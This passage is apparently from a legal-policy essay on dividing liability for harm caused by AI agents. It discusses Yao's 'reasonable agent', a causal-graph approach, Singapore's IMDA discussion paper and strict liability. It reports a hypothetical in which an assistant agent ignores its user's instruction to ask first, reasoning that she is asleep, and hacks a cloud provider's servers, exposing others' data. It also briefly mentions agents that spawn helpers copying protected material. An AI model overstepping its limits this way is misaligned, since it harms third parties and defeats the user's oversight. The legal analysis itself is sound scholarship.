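Every step in the pharmacy served the goal of filling the order, but the orchestrator gave an instruction to dispense medicine without anyone confirming the dose. Dispensing medicine affects an outsider and is hard to undo. Under Yao's test, fault would therefore lie with the seller for allowing this and with the pharmacy for switching off the check. Yao says a user's informed choice to let an agent run unsupervised can increase the user's share of the fault, but does not excuse a design that lets the agent take any consequential step by itself. This divides fault fairly between the seller and the pharmacy. The test is less helpful on the dosing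 provider because it concerns a person working with an agent, and Yao accepts that chains of agents will complicate the evidence. For defendants who can't pay, Yao suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds.

Yao also describes the "reasonable agent" a careful developer would build. It would ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check regularly that it is still doing what the user wanted, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. This is probably the most useful part for incentives, because a firm can find out what the law expects before an accident, and a court can inspect the system to see whether it had these features.

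*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing the accident as a graph of causal links between people, firms and AI systems, and dividing the blame along those links. Since software has no state of mind, the court would look at observable features, with the agent's pursuit of goals standing in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. In one example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates helpers that copy protected material on a huge scale. Under current law, both the user and the developer may escape liability, because the user gave a lawful instruction and the developer can argue that its tool has many lawful uses. The graph would let the court trace the copying back to human choices.

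For the pharmacy, the evidence about safeguards would matter most, since the orchestrator had no rule against bare numbers and the pharmacy had removed its own check. A graph of this kind could help a jury divide the fault. But because it is used after an accident, it gives a firm little idea in advance of what it might owe. It also has gaps wherever a firm kept no records, and it doesn't help when a defendant is too poor to pay.

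### Singapore's discussion paper

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports the discussions of a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The group had more than twenty members, including academics, practising lawyers and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. A majority thought the common law could deal with many cases, but the group expected claimants to have serious practical difficulty with proof. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

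Much of the paper concerns a hypothetical case. Alice has told her personal assistant agent, from Company Y, to ask her before any sensitive step. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document hosted by cloud provider Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers, which causes more downtime and exposes the documents of other people, some of whom become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent says that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class might fill up. A firebreak would have required either that Y accept liability for the hack or that the agent wait until morning.

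The group worked out what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it.

| Party | What it controls | What care might have meant here |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who may use it | Possibly blocking websites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
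| Company Y | The agent's design, instructions, tools and approval features | Testing for unsafe behaviour; offering human oversight; disclosing remaining risks |
| Alice | Goals, limits and approvals | Asking the agent to confirm sensitive steps, as she did; perhaps monitoring it |
| Cloud provider Z | Almost nothing in the agent | Standard cybersecurity, which it had; perhaps measures against agents |

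This is a good way to organise a negligence claim, but the case involves only one AI agent, so the table has no row for a second firm's agent. An annex fits the pharmacy example better. It lists the firm that provides an orchestration system separately from the firm that operates it, and gives routing errors and missing error handling as typical mistakes by the provider. The careless selection rules would then count as the seller's mistake, even if the pharmacy ran the orchestrator.

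The group's harder problem was that the hack might have happened even if everyone in the table had taken reasonable care. Company Y might not even owe Z a duty of care in Singapore, because a duty to Z would come close to a duty to the whole world. Foreseeability is another obstacle, though Singapore courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the way it came about was. A firm that deploys a trading agent should expect financial losses, even if it didn't expect the agent to steal. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the firms have accepted that risk. Others thought hacking was too far removed from booking a class. The pharmacy's patient would have less trouble on both points, since the pharmacy knows its patients and an overdose is an obvious danger of dispensing medicine.

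### Should liability for agents be strict?

The Singapore group split over strict liability. Supporters of strict liability wanted victims to be able to collect compensation without first establishing whether the fault lay in the training, the design or the deployment. In one version, a defined set of firms would be liable to the victim and would then divide the loss among themselves. Because dividing the loss could take years, one firm might pay the victim first and recover from the others later. The law could assign this role to a firm because it has the money to pay or because it is close to the victim.

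These two criteria conflict in the pharmacy case, where the pharmacy is closest to the patient but a model developer probably has the most money. The firm that pays first also risks failing to recover the other firms' shares. If the cap held, a pharmacy that paid first could recover only $6,000 from the seller, so the rule would need to override such caps, as the Future of Life Institute's bill appears to do. The patient would then get the money quickly, and each firm's final share could still depend on its fault.

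Opponents worried that open-ended liability might keep firms out of some markets. Strict liability has traditionally applied to dangers with a fairly clear scope, such as explosives or defective goods, while harm from an agent can spread widely. The group discussed several limits, including a cap on damages and restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers. Each limit also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the seller is strictly liable but only up to $500,000, and the dosing provider labels its units. Checking the units would then save the seller only $5,000 a year, so the seller would not spend $8,000 on the check.

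Another suggestion was to limit liability to harm one or two "hops" away. IMDA doesn't define a hop. If each firm or person counts as one, the pharmacy is one hop from the orchestrator's seller and the patient is two. A one-hop limit would leave the patient without a strict liability claim against the seller. Even a two-hop limit would protect the dosing provider, which is three hops from the patient. In the PocketOS case, a one-hop limit would exclude the rental businesses. The limit would also reward firms for adding intermediaries, so it is a poor fit for chains of agents. A limit based on the type of harm, such as physical injury, would not have this problem.

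Small firms are a more serious concern. An orchestrator's seller that can't buy insurance might close if it had to answer for every agent its software finds. The Future of Life Institute replies that small firms already carry much of the risk because developers pass it to them by contract. That is a reason to make developers pay for faulty models, but it doesn't help a small seller whose own rules caused the accident. The presumption is easier on such a seller, which can protect itself with an $8,000 check and good logs. A careful small firm also gains if the law makes its cheaper competitors take the same precautions. There is less reason to protect a dosing provider that can stay in business only because patients bear the losses from its mistakes.

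Some members of the group objected that strict liability treats firms that invest in testing the same as firms that don't. They are partly right, since a careful firm is still liable when an accident happens, but it has fewer accidents and so pays less over time. The objection is stronger when several firms split each loss and can free-ride on one another. Other members replied that a careful firm should still pay, since it released the agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

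Users might also become careless if somebody else always pays. For a consumer like Alice, the group suggested asking what a reasonable non-technical user would do, and was reluctant to expect constant monitoring. The pharmacy, however, is a business that fills prescriptions, and it switched off a check that would probably have caught the error. A strict rule for the seller can still leave the pharmacy liable for that decision. The seller would pay the patient and then recover the pharmacy's share, so the pharmacy would have a reason to switch the check back on.
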